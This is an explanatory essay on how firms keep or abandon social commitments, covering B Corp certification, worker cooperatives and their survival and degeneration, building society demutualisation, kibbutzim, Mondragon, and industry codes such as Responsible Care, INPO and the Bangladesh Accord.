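Etsy, the online marketplace for handmade goods, was already a certified B Corp when it went public in 2015. To stay certified, it had to become a benefit corporation. In 2017 an activist investor criticised its spending, the board replaced the chief executive, and the company cut jobs. Later that year Etsy decided not to become a benefit corporation and let its certification lapse.

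The law at the time made it difficult for Etsy to convert, because holders of two-thirds of its shares would have had to agree. By Dammann's count, only one PBC was then listed on a stock exchange. Four years later Veeva needed only a simple majority, but its managers also wanted to convert. Etsy's new managers were under pressure to cut costs and raise profits, and an easier vote might not have changed their minds. Etsy stayed in business without its B Corp certification, as do most companies that give it up.

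Dr. Bronner's, a family-owned soap maker in California, left in 2025 for almost the opposite reason, objecting that B Lab's standards were too weak and that it had to share the label with multinationals whose labour and environmental records it considered poor. B Lab had been courting such companies since 2020, and Steiner and colleagues report that more than 90 businesses with revenues above $1 billion had been certified through that effort. Some smaller B Corps were also uneasy about this. In April 2025, after Dr. Bronner's had announced its departure, B Lab published the largest revision of its standards in its history, meant to make them more demanding.

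Dr. Bronner's complaint follows the logic of Güth and Kliemt's fruit traders, who could profit from honesty only if others could tell them apart from cheats. A label that admits weaker companies is worth less to the strict ones, which spend the most to earn it. If the strict ones leave, shoppers have even less reason to trust the label, and the next strictest company gains less by staying. A count of lapsed certificates would group Dr. Bronner's with Etsy, although Dr. Bronner's gave up only the label and kept its fair-trade supply chains and its cap on executive pay.

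## Cooperatives, mutuals and kibbutzim

Dr. Bronner's could drop a label and still treat its workers well because the family that owns the company wanted to. Workers in a cooperative don't depend on an owner's goodwill, because they own the firm. Each member has one vote, however much money they have invested, and the members share the surplus. Many cooperatives also promise their members secure jobs. These cooperatives give up laying people off in a slump and keeping the surplus for investors, both of which an ordinary firm can do to raise profit.

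A firm owned by its customers on similar terms is usually called a mutual. British building societies, which take savings and lend money for buying homes, are an example. The kibbutzim, communal settlements in Israel, went further than cooperatives or mutuals and paid every member the same, whatever their work.

### Why economists expected cooperatives to fail

The best-known argument is that cooperatives can invest too little. Suppose ten members could buy a machine for $60,000 that would add $20,000 a year to their surplus for six years. Each would give up $6,000 now and receive $2,000 a year. A member who plans to retire in two years would get back only $4,000, so she votes against it. A shareholder in an ordinary company could sell her shares after two years, at a price that reflected the four remaining years of returns. Most cooperatives own their capital collectively, so a departing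 member has nothing to sell. If enough members are close to leaving, the firm will reject worthwhile investments and fall behind.

Banks may also hesitate to lend to a worker cooperative because its members can vote themselves higher wages. Members who invest their savings in the firm can lose those savings and their jobs at once. Workers may also disagree about more things than shareholders do, such as hours, safety and how fast to work, which can slow decisions. If they settle on nearly equal pay, the most skilled may leave for firms that pay them more.

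The evidence doesn't support the main fears about cooperatives. In *The Performance of Workers' Cooperatives*, Pérotin reviewed several decades of research and found that cooperatives were never less productive than conventional firms and sometimes more so. In data on some 7,000 French firms, about 500 of them cooperatives, the cooperatives invested at least as much as the others in every industry. French and Italian law requires cooperatives to reinvest part of their profit, but most reinvest far more than they have to. Members who want their jobs to last seem to plan further ahead than theorists assumed.

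### Survival in Uruguay

The most careful comparison of survival comes from Uruguay. *Are Worker-Managed Firms Really More Likely to Fail?* (Burdín, 2013) uses monthly social security records to follow 29,125 firms that opened between January 1997 and July 2009, 223 of them controlled by their workers. By July 2009, 53% of the conventional firms had closed, compared with 40% of the worker-managed ones.

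The two groups differed in size, pay and industry, so Burdín estimated a Cox model, which multiplies a common hazard by a factor for each characteristic of the firm:

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × exp(*β*₁ × *COOP* + *β*₂ × *X*)

Here *h*₀(*t*) is the hazard that all firms share at age *t*, *COOP* is 1 for a worker-managed firm and 0 otherwise, and *X* stands for the firm's other characteristics. The model requires no assumption about how the shared hazard changes with age. In his preferred estimate, the hazard for worker-managed firms was about 0.71 times that for similar conventional firms, or 29% lower. If conventional firms closed at a steady 10% a year, 35 in 100 would remain after ten years, compared with 48 in 100 similar worker-managed firms.

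For that estimate, Burdín left out every firm that began with fewer than six workers, which removed 84% of the monthly records. He did this because Uruguayan law requires at least six members to found a cooperative, whereas 84% of the conventional firms started with fewer than six workers, and tiny firms close more often. He also adjusted for payroll tax, because cooperatives don't pay the employer's share on their members' wages. With firms of all sizes and no tax adjustment, the hazard was still 25% lower, so these choices affect the size of the difference but not its direction.

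The survival advantage of worker-managed firms depends on the industry. In services, their hazard of closing was 46% lower than that of conventional firms, but in manufacturing and transport there was no significant difference. This pattern fits the theory that cooperatives struggle to raise capital, because services need less equipment.

Burdín found that cooperatives in Uruguay had a survival advantage both in the deep recession of 1999 to 2002 and in the boom of 2004 to 2007, and that it was slightly larger in the boom. If members were simply keeping hopeless firms open because they had nowhere else to work, the advantage should have been larger in the recession. Steady employment seems to matter more. About a third of the advantage disappeared when Burdín accounted for how much each firm's workforce fluctuated. Pérotin reports that cooperatives in Italy, Uruguay and the United States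 respond to bad years mainly by cutting members' pay, whereas conventional firms cut jobs. Members can accept a pay cut more readily than other workers because they will decide when to reverse it.

Burdín couldn't rule out a selection effect, since unusually motivated workers may choose cooperatives, and cooperatives may choose safer industries. Dean (2024), in *Worker takeovers*, studied Uruguayan firms without these advantages, which had failed under ordinary owners before their workers took them over. These firms survived longer than either conventional firms or other cooperatives, but their workers earned less than workers at either, which helped keep the firms open.

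### Why there are so few of them

*The Relative Survival of Worker Cooperatives and Barriers to Their Creation* (Olsen 2013) reports similar results from studies in Britain, Canada, France, Israel and Uruguay. Where a study had no local firms to compare the cooperatives with, Olsen used American ones.

| Worker cooperatives | Time until half had closed | Same measure for conventional firms |
|---|---|---|
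| Uruguay, 1997–2009 | 7 years | 5 years |
| Britain, founded 1975–81 | At least 5 years | 4 years |
| Britain, founded 1982–83 | 3 years | 4 years |
| Israel, founded 1924–92 | 4 years | 4 years (US) |
| Atlantic Canada | More than 16 years | 4 years (US) |

The definitions and methods vary too much for a meaningful average, and the Canadian figure is very different from the others. But only one group of cooperatives did worse than the firms it was compared with. Pérotin's figures for France show a smaller gap, with 10% of cooperatives and 11% of conventional firms closing each year between 1979 and 2002.

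If cooperatives don't fail more often, they must be rare because people seldom start them. Olsen estimates that Americans have founded only about two thousand since the late eighteenth century, and a 2009 census found 223 in operation. He calculates that a founder can expect to recover his investment only if annual profit divided by capital is at least 1/*t*, where *t* is the number of years the firm is expected to last. If half of new firms close within five years, profit has to be at least a fifth of the capital every year. An ordinary entrepreneur faces the same odds, but is more likely to have savings or collateral for a loan. The entrepreneur also keeps all the profit if the business succeeds, while a founder of a twenty-member cooperative keeps a twentieth of it and has to negotiate the rules with nineteen other people.

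Olsen's conclusion that the cooperative form is not a competitive handicap goes a little too far, because the obstacles to founding a cooperative also affect which groups succeed in founding one. If only groups with an exceptionally good plan or strong mutual trust get as far as opening, their firms should survive better than average, so merely equal survival could hide a handicap. Olsen also finds it puzzling that hardly any American cooperatives began with workers buying an established firm. Such buyers avoid most of these obstacles, since they can borrow against the firm's assets and the firm has already survived its riskiest years.

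### How a cooperative can prosper and stop being one

All these studies count firms that close, but a cooperative can also stay open and gradually stop being cooperative. Socialists worried about this a century ago. Errasti, Bretos and colleagues (2018) trace the idea to Sidney and Beatrice Webb, who thought that "democracies of producers" would turn into "associations of capitalists" as members hired outsiders to do the work. Economists call this idea the degeneration thesis, and Avner Ben-Ner set out its logic in 1984.

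Suppose ten members share a surplus of 1,000, so each gets 100. One retires, and the others replace her with an employee who does the same work for a wage of 60. Nine members now share 940, and each gets about 104. When the next member retires, the remaining eight can do the same and get 110 each.

| Members | Employees | Income of each member |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 100 |
| 9 | 1 | 104 |
| 8 | 2 | 110 |
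| 5 | 5 | 140 |
| 2 | 8 | 260 |
| 1 | 9 | 460 |

With *m* members left, each gets 60 + 400/*m*, so the gain from each replacement grows as members become fewer. The first replacement gives each remaining member only about 4 more, which they might well forgo on principle, but the last gives the remaining member 200 more. By then one owner employs nine people, but a study of survival would still count the firm as a successful cooperative.

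The arithmetic assumes that employees work as well as members do. Ben-Ner noted that if members are more productive because they share in profits and decisions, replacing them with employees may not be profitable. The arithmetic also assumes that the firm can keep the employee's share of the surplus for its members. French law prevents this by requiring cooperatives to share the workers' part of the profit among members and employees on the same terms. In the example, the new employee would then receive 100 like everyone else, and the nine members would gain nothing by excluding him from membership. Other countries limit hiring directly. Uruguay gives cooperatives their tax advantages only if they have no more than one permanent employee for every five members, and an Italian cooperative must pay at least half its wages to members.

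How often degeneration happens seems to depend on such rules. In Israel's urban worker cooperatives, which are separate from the kibbutzim, non-member employees usually made up more than 40% of the workforce after 1950 and more than half after 1980, according to research that Olsen summarises. In many Estonian firms that passed to their employees after communism, managers kept new workers from becoming owners. By contrast, *The Viability of Employee-Owned Firms* (Estrin and Jones, 1992) found no sign of degeneration among French cooperatives in the 1970s, many of which were still healthy after fifty years.

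Uruguay falls somewhere between these cases. About a quarter of the cooperatives registered there had too many non-member employees at the outset to count as worker-managed in Burdín's study. Dean (2019), in *Do successful worker-managed firms degenerate?*, found that such employees made up a growing share of cooperatives' workers between 1996 and 2013. If members were trying to keep a growing surplus to themselves, this share should have been larger in more successful cooperatives, but it wasn't. Burdín's survival result also held when he dropped the cooperatives that had exceeded the limit on employees on average over their lives.

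These findings contradict the claim that degeneration is inevitable, but nobody has measured how common it is across countries. A head count can also miss what it is like to work in such a firm. Wren and others followed two firms for ten years after their workers took ownership, and concluded that the owners' better working lives had come to depend on exploiting employees who were not members.

Members can also give up the principle all at once by selling the firm. Pérotin describes this as common where members own shares that rise in value, as at the bus companies that British workers bought in the 1990s and the plywood cooperatives of the American north-west. French and Italian cooperatives prevent it with an asset lock, which bars members from ever dividing the collectively owned capital among themselves. If the firm closes, the remaining capital goes to another cooperative or a charity.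 The members can't cash out, much like the directors of a foundation that owns a company.

### The building societies' windfalls

British building societies had something close to an asset lock until 1986. Savers and borrowers were both members, each with one vote, and the law made it so hard to wind up a healthy society that members could not get at its reserves. The Building Societies Act 1986 then allowed a society to become a shareholder-owned bank if three-quarters of the savers who voted and a majority of the borrowers agreed. Few people expected many societies to convert, but conversion gave members a way to get at the reserves, which had reached some £16 billion by the mid-1990s.

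Cook, Deakin and Hughes (2001), in *Mutuality and Corporate Governance*, explain why so many building societies converted into companies. The Building Societies Act 1986 restricted special rights to shares to people who had been members for at least two years. This was supposed to keep others from joining just before a conversion to collect a share of the reserves. But when Abbey National, the second-largest society, prepared to convert in 1989, a judge ruled that it could give free shares to newer members as well. Anyone could now open an account in the hope that the society's members would vote to convert, and the press called people who did so carpetbaggers.

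Members gained quickly. Abbey National gave each of its 5 million members 100 free shares priced at 130p, according to The Independent, and a member who kept them had shares worth £1,221 ten years later. When Bradford & Bingley's members voted in 1999, the projected average payout was £2,000, but the typical 250 shares were worth £610 after the first day's trading. That was still six times the £100 that many carpetbaggers had deposited and could also withdraw.

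Borrowers had less to gain. A building society pays no dividends, so it can charge less for loans or pay more on savings. In 1999 the average gap between the two rates was about half a percentage point smaller at building societies than at the big commercial lenders. On a £50,000 mortgage, half a point costs £250 a year, which would use up a £1,000 windfall in four years. Cook and colleagues cite a calculation that borrowers typically became worse off after four years. At Bradford & Bingley, 60% of the borrowers who voted wanted to stay mutual. Overall, 62% of the vote was for conversion, which fell short of the legal threshold, but the board went ahead with preparations.

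Managers often gained too. When Lloyds Bank took over the Cheltenham & Gloucester, its chief executive stood to receive share options worth four times his salary. Boards usually said they needed to raise capital, but the societies that converted already had more capital than those that stayed mutual, and they aimed to reduce it afterwards. The building societies' trade association helped pay for Cook and colleagues' research, which is a reason for some caution about their view of the motives. Stephens (2001), in *Building Societies Demutualisation in the UK*, similarly found that most societies still had a choice despite changes in the industry, and rejected the idea that mutual ownership had become redundant.

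The conversions from 1995 to early 1999 took two-thirds of the sector's assets out of mutual ownership. None of the converted societies is still an independent company. The Building Societies Association (BSA), in its *List of demutualised building societies*, names ten, of which four went straight to a larger bank. The other six floated on the stock market:

| Society | Floated | What became of it |
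|---|---|---|
| Abbey National | 1989 | Bought by Santander, 2004 |
| Alliance & Leicester | 1997 | Bought by Santander, 2008 |
| Halifax | 1997 | Merged with Bank of Scotland, 2001; part of Lloyds since 2009 |
| Woolwich | 1997 | Bought by Barclays, 2000 |
| Northern Rock | 1997 | Nationalised, 2008 |
| Bradford & Bingley | 2000 | Mortgages nationalised and savings business sold, 2008 |

Northern Rock had been doing well when a parliamentary group examined demutualisation in 2006, but two years later the government owned it. MPA, a mortgage trade publication, quotes the bank's spokesperson as telling the inquiry that "mutual status does not encourage efficiency".

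These firms might not have survived as mutuals. Building societies had been merging for decades, and their number fell from 481 in 1970 to 130 in 1988, before any had converted. Britannia fought off the carpetbaggers but later merged into the Co-operative Bank. But when one building society absorbs another, the members still own the business, whereas all ten of these firms left mutual ownership for good.

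The building societies that stayed mutual protected themselves by removing the reward for joining in the hope of a conversion windfall. Since 3 November 1997, Nationwide, the largest of them, has required most new members to sign over to charity any windfall from a conversion. Its new applications fell from 3,000 a day at the height of the speculation to about 500, according to The Independent. Skipton raised its minimum deposit to as much as £5,000 and saw a similar fall, but a high minimum also turns away people with little to save. The charity clause costs nothing to people who join only to save. It didn't bind existing members, so its protection must have been weakest at the start, and it grows as those members close their accounts or die.

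In 1997 the UK Parliament also made it harder for a small group of members to force a vote. The *Co-operatives, Mutuals and Friendly Societies Act 2023* gave the Treasury power to make rules that let mutuals lock up their surplus by law. Such rules would restore something like the protection that building societies had before 1986.

### Equal pay on the kibbutz

The traditional kibbutz risked losing its most productive members, even though nobody could buy the kibbutz itself. It owned nearly everything in common and gave its members equal incomes, so an engineer and a kitchen worker had the same standard of living. This insured everyone against illness, bad luck or a lack of talent, but it also gave the engineer a reason to leave, because an employer in the city would pay her more.

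In *The Limits of Equality* (2008), the economist Ran Abramitzky studied how equal sharing had lasted so long despite this. He found that more productive members were indeed more likely to leave, but that a kibbutz's wealth helped to keep them. Members couldn't take a share of the common property with them, so the richer the kibbutz, the more they gave up by leaving.

Suppose a kibbutz has 100 members, half of whom produce 140 a year and half 60, and all could earn the same amounts outside. They pool their income and get 100 each. A skilled member would earn 40 more by leaving, but she stays if good housing and other common property are worth 50 a year to her. If the kibbutz then falls into debt and those benefits shrink to 20, she would be better off by 20 if she left. If 25 of the 50 skilled members go, income per head falls to 87, so the remaining 25 have even more to gain by leaving.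 The kibbutz could prevent this by paying skilled members 120 and the others 80, but it would no longer be paying everyone equally.

In 1985 the Israeli government brought high inflation under control, and real interest rates rose sharply. Many kibbutzim had borrowed heavily and could not repay their debts. The crisis hit some much harder than others, which let Abramitzky compare them. Those that remained wealthier were more likely to keep equal sharing, while poorer ones tended to move towards paying members according to their work. Kibbutzim with a stronger ideological commitment also kept equal sharing longer. The comparison is imperfect because a kibbutz's debts partly reflected its own earlier decisions, and well-run communities may differ in other ways. Still, it is good evidence that members' belief in equality wasn't enough by itself to sustain equal sharing. Most kibbutzim eventually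 introduced differences in pay, and most of them still exist.

Ordinary cooperatives face a milder version of the same pressure. In *Buying Out the Means of Production*, Benveniste (2025) compared Italian firms bought by their workers with similar firms that restructured under conventional owners. The worker-owned firms cut pay most for their highest earners, and the people who left them had been better paid than those who left the other firms. Burdín found that able members of Uruguayan cooperatives were less likely to quit when conventional firms had less to offer them. Egalitarian firms are therefore under the most pressure when their competitors are doing well.

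### Mondragon and the end of Fagor

Mondragon, a group of cooperatives in Spain's Basque Country, tried to get its firms through bad years by having them insure one another. It is the largest worker-owned group in the world, and Pérotin put its workforce at about 85,000. When one cooperative had too little work, others took in its members. Members also sometimes accepted lower pay to save jobs, as they did two years in a row at the supermarket chain Eroski.

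The promise of a secure job covered members only. After the financial crisis of 2008, Mondragon cut 10,000 jobs, overwhelmingly those of employees who were not members. Its cooperatives limit the share of non-members they may employ, but the group had also expanded by buying ordinary companies, whose workers had no vote. GEO, a website about cooperatives, describes this as a trend toward degeneration and reports on an attempt to reverse it at Tafalla, a factory belonging to the car-parts maker Fagor Ederlan, where 485 of the 688 workers had become members by 2014.

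The failure of Fagor Electrodomésticos showed that the Mondragon cooperatives would not support a struggling cooperative indefinitely. Fagor made household appliances and had grown out of the first Mondragon cooperative. It borrowed to expand abroad, and then the Spanish housing market collapsed and fewer people fitted new kitchens. Its members took pay cuts, and the other cooperatives supported it financially for several years. When it asked for more money in the autumn of 2013, the group refused, judging that another rescue would not make the company viable, and Fagor went into insolvency.

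The refusal was hard on Fagor's members, many of whom lost savings they had put into the firm, but a promise to rescue any cooperative at any cost could have brought down the healthy ones too. The group kept much of its promise about jobs by finding places in other cooperatives for many of the members and arranging early retirement for others. Workers at Fagor's foreign factories, who were employees and not members, had no such claim on the group.

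## Industry codes that were kept and codes that collapsed

Mondragon's cooperatives could share the cost of a bad year because they belonged to one group. Competing companies don't, but they can agree to follow an industry code, a shared set of rules of conduct. The clean dye works would not need generous customers or patient investors if the other works in town cleaned their water too.

Firms often agree to a code after one firm's misconduct has hurt the others. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox describe how the American chemical industry lost the public's trust in the 1980s, especially after a leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of people with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so even a careful company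 could do little on its own to restore its reputation.

A company that ignores its industry's code can free ride, benefiting from the industry's better name while saving the cost of complying. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, discusses two related problems, adverse selection, in which the worst firms join to hide behind the code's good name, and moral hazard, in which firms sign up and then make little effort.

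### When a firm gains by staying

Suppose every dye factory in a town earns $100,000 a year while they all keep a code on clean water. A factory that stops cleaning its water can cut its price, take customers from the others and earn $130,000 for one year. The others then abandon the code too, the town responds with a harsh law, and each factory earns $90,000 a year from then on. In thousands of dollars, the one-time gain from breaking the code, *g*, is 30, and the loss in each later year, *L*, is 10.

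Whether the owner gains by breaking the code depends on how much she cares about later years. Let *δ* be the weight she puts on next year compared with this one, so that at *δ* = 0.9 she values a dollar next year at 90 cents today. All the later losses together are then worth *L*(*δ* + *δ*² + *δ*³ + …), which adds up to *Lδ*/(1 − *δ*). She stays if this is at least as large as *g*, which means that

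*δ* ≥ *g*/(*g* + *L*)

In the example, she needs a weight of at least 30/40, or 0.75. At 5% interest in a market certain to last, her weight is 1/1.05, or about 0.95, so she keeps the code.

She may not keep the code if one firm is likely to win the market soon. If there is a 30% chance each year that one firm takes all the customers for good, she has only a 70% chance of still being in business to suffer the later losses. The weight she gives next year's losses falls to 0.7/1.05, or 0.67, so she breaks the code.

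Hidden breaches also make a code harder to keep. If the other works take two years to notice, she collects the gain twice before her losses begin, and the condition becomes *δ*² ≥ 0.75, or a weight of at least 0.87. If they take four years, the required weight is 0.93. Codes with many members are also harder to keep, because one firm's breach may not make the code collapse. If a breach has an even chance of doing so, the expected loss halves to 5 a year and the required weight rises to 30/35, or 0.86.

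A penalty helps a great deal. A $20,000 fine for breaking the code would reduce her gain to 10 and the required weight to 0.5.

Patience doesn't help if the firms lose nothing when the code collapses. If *L* is zero, the required weight is 1, so owners would have to care as much about next year as about this one, and hardly any do. Self-interest therefore can't sustain a code that protects only people downstream. Meeting the condition makes staying possible but doesn't guarantee it. An owner who expects the others to leave next month has little reason to wait, like the doctor whose competitor is already lax.

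### Two codes that collapsed

American distillers agreed to keep liquor advertising off radio from 1936 and off television from 1948, according to the Minnesota Daily. No law required this. The ban probably cost them little as long as liquor brands competed mainly with one another, since commercials for rival whiskies would have partly cancelled each other out.

Seagram, the maker of Crown Royal whisky, broke the ban gradually. The Los Angeles Times' *Seagram Plans More TV Ads for Whiskey* describes a first commercial in March 1996, during a little-watched equestrian event on cable television. In June, Seagram showed the same commercial on an NBC affiliate in Corpus Christi, Texas, where it drew about 100 calls from consumers with mixed opinions. Other distillers soon followed, and by October most members of the trade association, the Distilled Spirits Council, reportedly wanted to end the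 ban (Cato Institute, 1998). The council dropped it on 7 November. Within two years of the first commercials, Seagram had advertised in 51 television markets and 119 radio markets (Los Angeles Times, 1998).

Seagram's stated reason, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Other News* (1996), was that the ban penalised distillers while beer and wine faced no restrictions. The code had never covered some of the distillers' closest competitors, so its members were at a disadvantage even if they all complied. The Christian Science Monitor's *Furor Brewing Over Seagram Plan for More TV Liquor Ads* adds that liquor sales had been falling for 15 years. Distillers therefore had less future income to protect by keeping the code.

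The distillers also had less to fear from breaking the code than they might have had earlier. President Clinton and the head of the broadcasting regulator both criticised Seagram, but the council's president argued that the First Amendment protected such advertising. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press says that a Supreme Court decision partly prompted the council's change of policy. If the courts were likely to strike down a legal ban, the distillers risked little by ending their voluntary one.

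The council kept its wider code on advertising content. A review board considers complaints and urges companies to change or withdraw advertisements that break the rules. The Distilled Spirits Council's *Semi-Annual Code Report* for late 2005 claims that members had complied with every decision for decades. Even if this is true, changing an occasional advertisement costs much less than staying off television.

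The Net-Zero Banking Alliance lasted four years. Banks formed it in 2021 with United Nations support and pledged to bring their lending and investment into line with net-zero carbon emissions by 2050. At its peak, it had nearly 150 members that together held more than 40% of the world's banking assets, according to Mexico Business News' *UN-Backed Net-Zero Banking Alliance Shuts Down* (2025).

The departures began in the United States in late 2024, after Donald Trump won the presidential election promising more oil drilling. ESG Dive (2025) reports that they then spread to Canada and beyond. Singapore Law Watch (2025) attributes the first exits to fear of antitrust lawsuits, and some American lawmakers alleged that membership broke antitrust rules. In April 2025 the alliance gave its remaining members more flexibility, according to Argus Media's *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative*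 (2025). In August it paused its work and asked members to vote on its future, and on 3 October it announced that they had voted to close it.

The repeated-game condition helps explain why the alliance fell apart so easily. A bank that left escaped the threat of a lawsuit at once, while the harm from a warmer climate would be spread across the world and barely affect that bank's profits. Membership may also have required little of banks before lawsuits became a worry. The Sierra Club's *US Banks Quit Climate Alliances and Targets* cites studies showing that banks kept financing new fossil fuel projects.

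Some banks kept their climate promises after leaving the alliance, just as Dr. Bronner's kept its practices after giving up a label. By early 2025, Wells Fargo had dropped its climate targets, but the other five major American banks still had theirs. Singapore's banks also continued with their plans after the alliance closed. Without a code, companies that keep such targets rely on their own managers to resist the pressure to drop them.

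### A code that lasted but changed little

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme has survived. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) says that nearly 1,200 of its members' facilities undergo outside audits. Reinhardt and colleagues judged the programme largely ineffective, a verdict that can be checked against good public data on pollution.

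The industry's trade association required every member to adopt the programme, whose codes contained more than 100 management practices but no limit on pollution. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet the rule on reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Companies graded their own progress each year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association didn't expel anyone for falling short.

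Outsiders had trouble finding out what members were doing. In 1992, campaigners telephoned 192 member facilities to ask nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. Of the facilities, 58% responded, and only 17% of those answered all nine questions (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014, *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*).

King and Lenox studied 3,606 chemical facilities between 1987 and 1996, using the emissions that factories must report to the federal government. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. Companies that joined Responsible Care were already dirtier than similar companies. They were also better known, judging by the number of business students who recognised their names or brands.

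After joining, members cleaned up more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time, this difference was no longer statistically significant, but few firms had joined or left, so this comparison relied on few cases. Members did not improve faster in any version of the analysis. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, and firms outside the programme accounted for the faster progress after 1990. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn campaigners' attention to the firms that hadn't joined.

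A selection effect could explain some of this. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove it by looking at pressure on a company's other plants. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example that political pressure over a plant in New Jersey may persuade a company to join Responsible Care, but shouldn't directly change the emissions of its plant in Louisiana. If plants owned by companies that joined for such reasons become cleaner, the programme is probably the cause.

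Across 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, membership in the programme raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside it. The average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4% a year, so the increase offset more than three years of typical cuts. An earlier draft of the study, which used a smaller sample, found no average difference in most analyses and an increase of 7–9%, relative to plant size, in a few. The size of the harm is therefore uncertain, but neither version found evidence that membership reduced pollution on average.

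Membership could plausibly lead a company to pollute more because it works like insurance. King and Lenox note that after an accident or a lawsuit, a member can point to the code as evidence of good intentions. If campaigners and officials also leave members alone, a company has less reason to spend money on cleaner production.

The programme did better on safety. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. Simply matching members with similar non-members gave a smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents a year for every 100 plants. Companies had more reason of their own to follow the advice on accidents, because an explosion destroys their equipment and stops production, while most of the harm from toxic emissions falls on other people.

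The association announced in 2002 that members would need certificates from independent auditors, and every member had to complete an audit by the end of 2007. The requirement, which looks suited to exposing hidden breaches, seems to have changed little. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities.

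One likely reason is that the auditors check whether a company has a system for setting and reviewing its goals, but don't require any particular level of emissions. The programme also required little that companies didn't already have to do. In a draft of the emissions study, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) report that laws covered 75% of the programme's original activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988.

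### Codes with someone to enforce them

Andrew King later argued in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programmes also need pressure from regulators or campaigners. The American nuclear power industry has faced strong pressure of this kind since the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in 1979. Later that year, it created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect its plants.

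Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* is the classic account of how INPO works. Before the Three Mile Island accident, each utility ran its plants with little regard for the others. Afterwards, the utilities understood that another accident at any plant might turn the public against all of them. An executive quoted by Claims Journal (2010) said the industry knew "we sink or swim together". In terms of the repeated game, each member could lose its whole nuclear business if the code collapsed.

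The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as a possible model for oil drilling. About every two years, an INPO team of some 20 people spends two weeks at each nuclear site. A third of the team are permanent inspectors, and the rest come from other utilities, so they know from their own work how a well-run plant should operate. INPO grades each site from 1 (best) to 5, and once a year its president reveals all the grades to the utilities' chief executives in a private meeting. An executive whose site gets a 4 has to explain the grade at the meeting, and a site that gets a 5 is shut down.

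Insurance adds a financial penalty. The industry's mutual insurer charges sites with good grades less. It also requires each utility to belong to INPO or arrange equally strict oversight, and a utility that left INPO could lose its coverage.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can go further and close a plant, as it did at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. From December 1984, INPO inspectors reported serious problems there, including employees asleep on the job, and the owner's response didn't satisfy them. After the shutdown, an industry panel that INPO convened condemned the owner's plan for reopening, and several top executives eventually lost their jobs.

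INPO's budget was $99 million in 2010, or about $950,000 for each of the country's 104 reactors, not counting the cost of any repairs. Even so, every company licensed to run or build a commercial nuclear plant has remained a member, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). The oil spill commission credits INPO with part of the industry's improvement since the 1980s, which included far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns.

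It is hard to tell how large that part was. All the utilities joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with, and the government tightened its own rules after the accident. The Union of Concerned Scientists has questioned whether INPO inspects every plant strictly enough and whether an industry-funded organisation can be impartial. The grades remain confidential, which may make employees more candid but stops outsiders from checking them.

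INPO also had an easier task than most industry codes. King and Lenox note that it involved few companies and that regulation limited economic competition among them. A utility that spent more on safety had less reason than a chemical company to fear a cheaper competitor. INPO is therefore strong evidence that firms will keep a demanding code when others can punish them, but weaker evidence about firms in a highly competitive market.

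Electric utilities did less well with coal ash, where no regulator was ready to step in. After political opposition blocked regulation, they relied on a voluntary plan to manage the waste. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of it. The oil spill commission cites the case to argue that self-policing should supplement government oversight and never replace it.

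In Bangladesh, clothing companies gave trade unions the power to enforce a safety agreement. On 23 April 2013, large cracks appeared in Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building with several garment factories. The building's shops and bank closed the next day, but several thousand garment workers went in. The building collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people. A month later, more than 40 clothing companies signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety with global and Bangladeshi unions, according to the Clean Clothes Campaign's *The History behind the Bangladesh Fire and Safety Accord* (2013). About 200 brands eventually joined.

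The Bangladesh Accord is a contract that requires independent inspections, mandatory repairs and public reporting, and the parties can enforce these duties through international arbitration (Essex Court Chambers, 2018). The unions have used arbitration in two cases (Pogust Goodhead, 2021). After a settlement, lawyers warned companies to consider their potential liability before signing a renewed agreement in 2018 (The Fashion Law, *As Brands Adopt New Bangladesh Accord*).

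Many codes lack a party with a strong incentive to enforce them, and including the unions as parties provides one. A clothing brand has little reason to pay for a legal case against a competitor that neglects repairs, because most of the benefit would go to factory workers and other brands. The unions have more reason to bring a case because they represent the workers whom the neglect puts at risk.

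Walmart, Gap and other North American companies objected to the Accord's binding terms and open-ended costs. They set up a five-year programme that they controlled themselves, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. Both programmes inspected factories and oversaw repairs. NYU's *Five Years After Rana Plaza* concludes that foreign initiatives improved conditions in many factories but did not solve every problem.

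It is therefore hard to say how much the binding terms added, also because companies chose which programme to join and the more committed ones may have preferred the Accord. Anner (2018) argues in *Binding Power* that the terms changed how brands behaved and gave factory owners strong reasons to make repairs, partly because brands had to stop buying from unsafe suppliers. Donaghey and Reinecke found in *When Industrial Democracy meets Corporate Social Responsibility* that company-led programmes can solve problems well in the short run, but that lasting improvement requires a role for workers. The clearest advantage of the binding terms is that brands couldn't simply leave when public attention faded.

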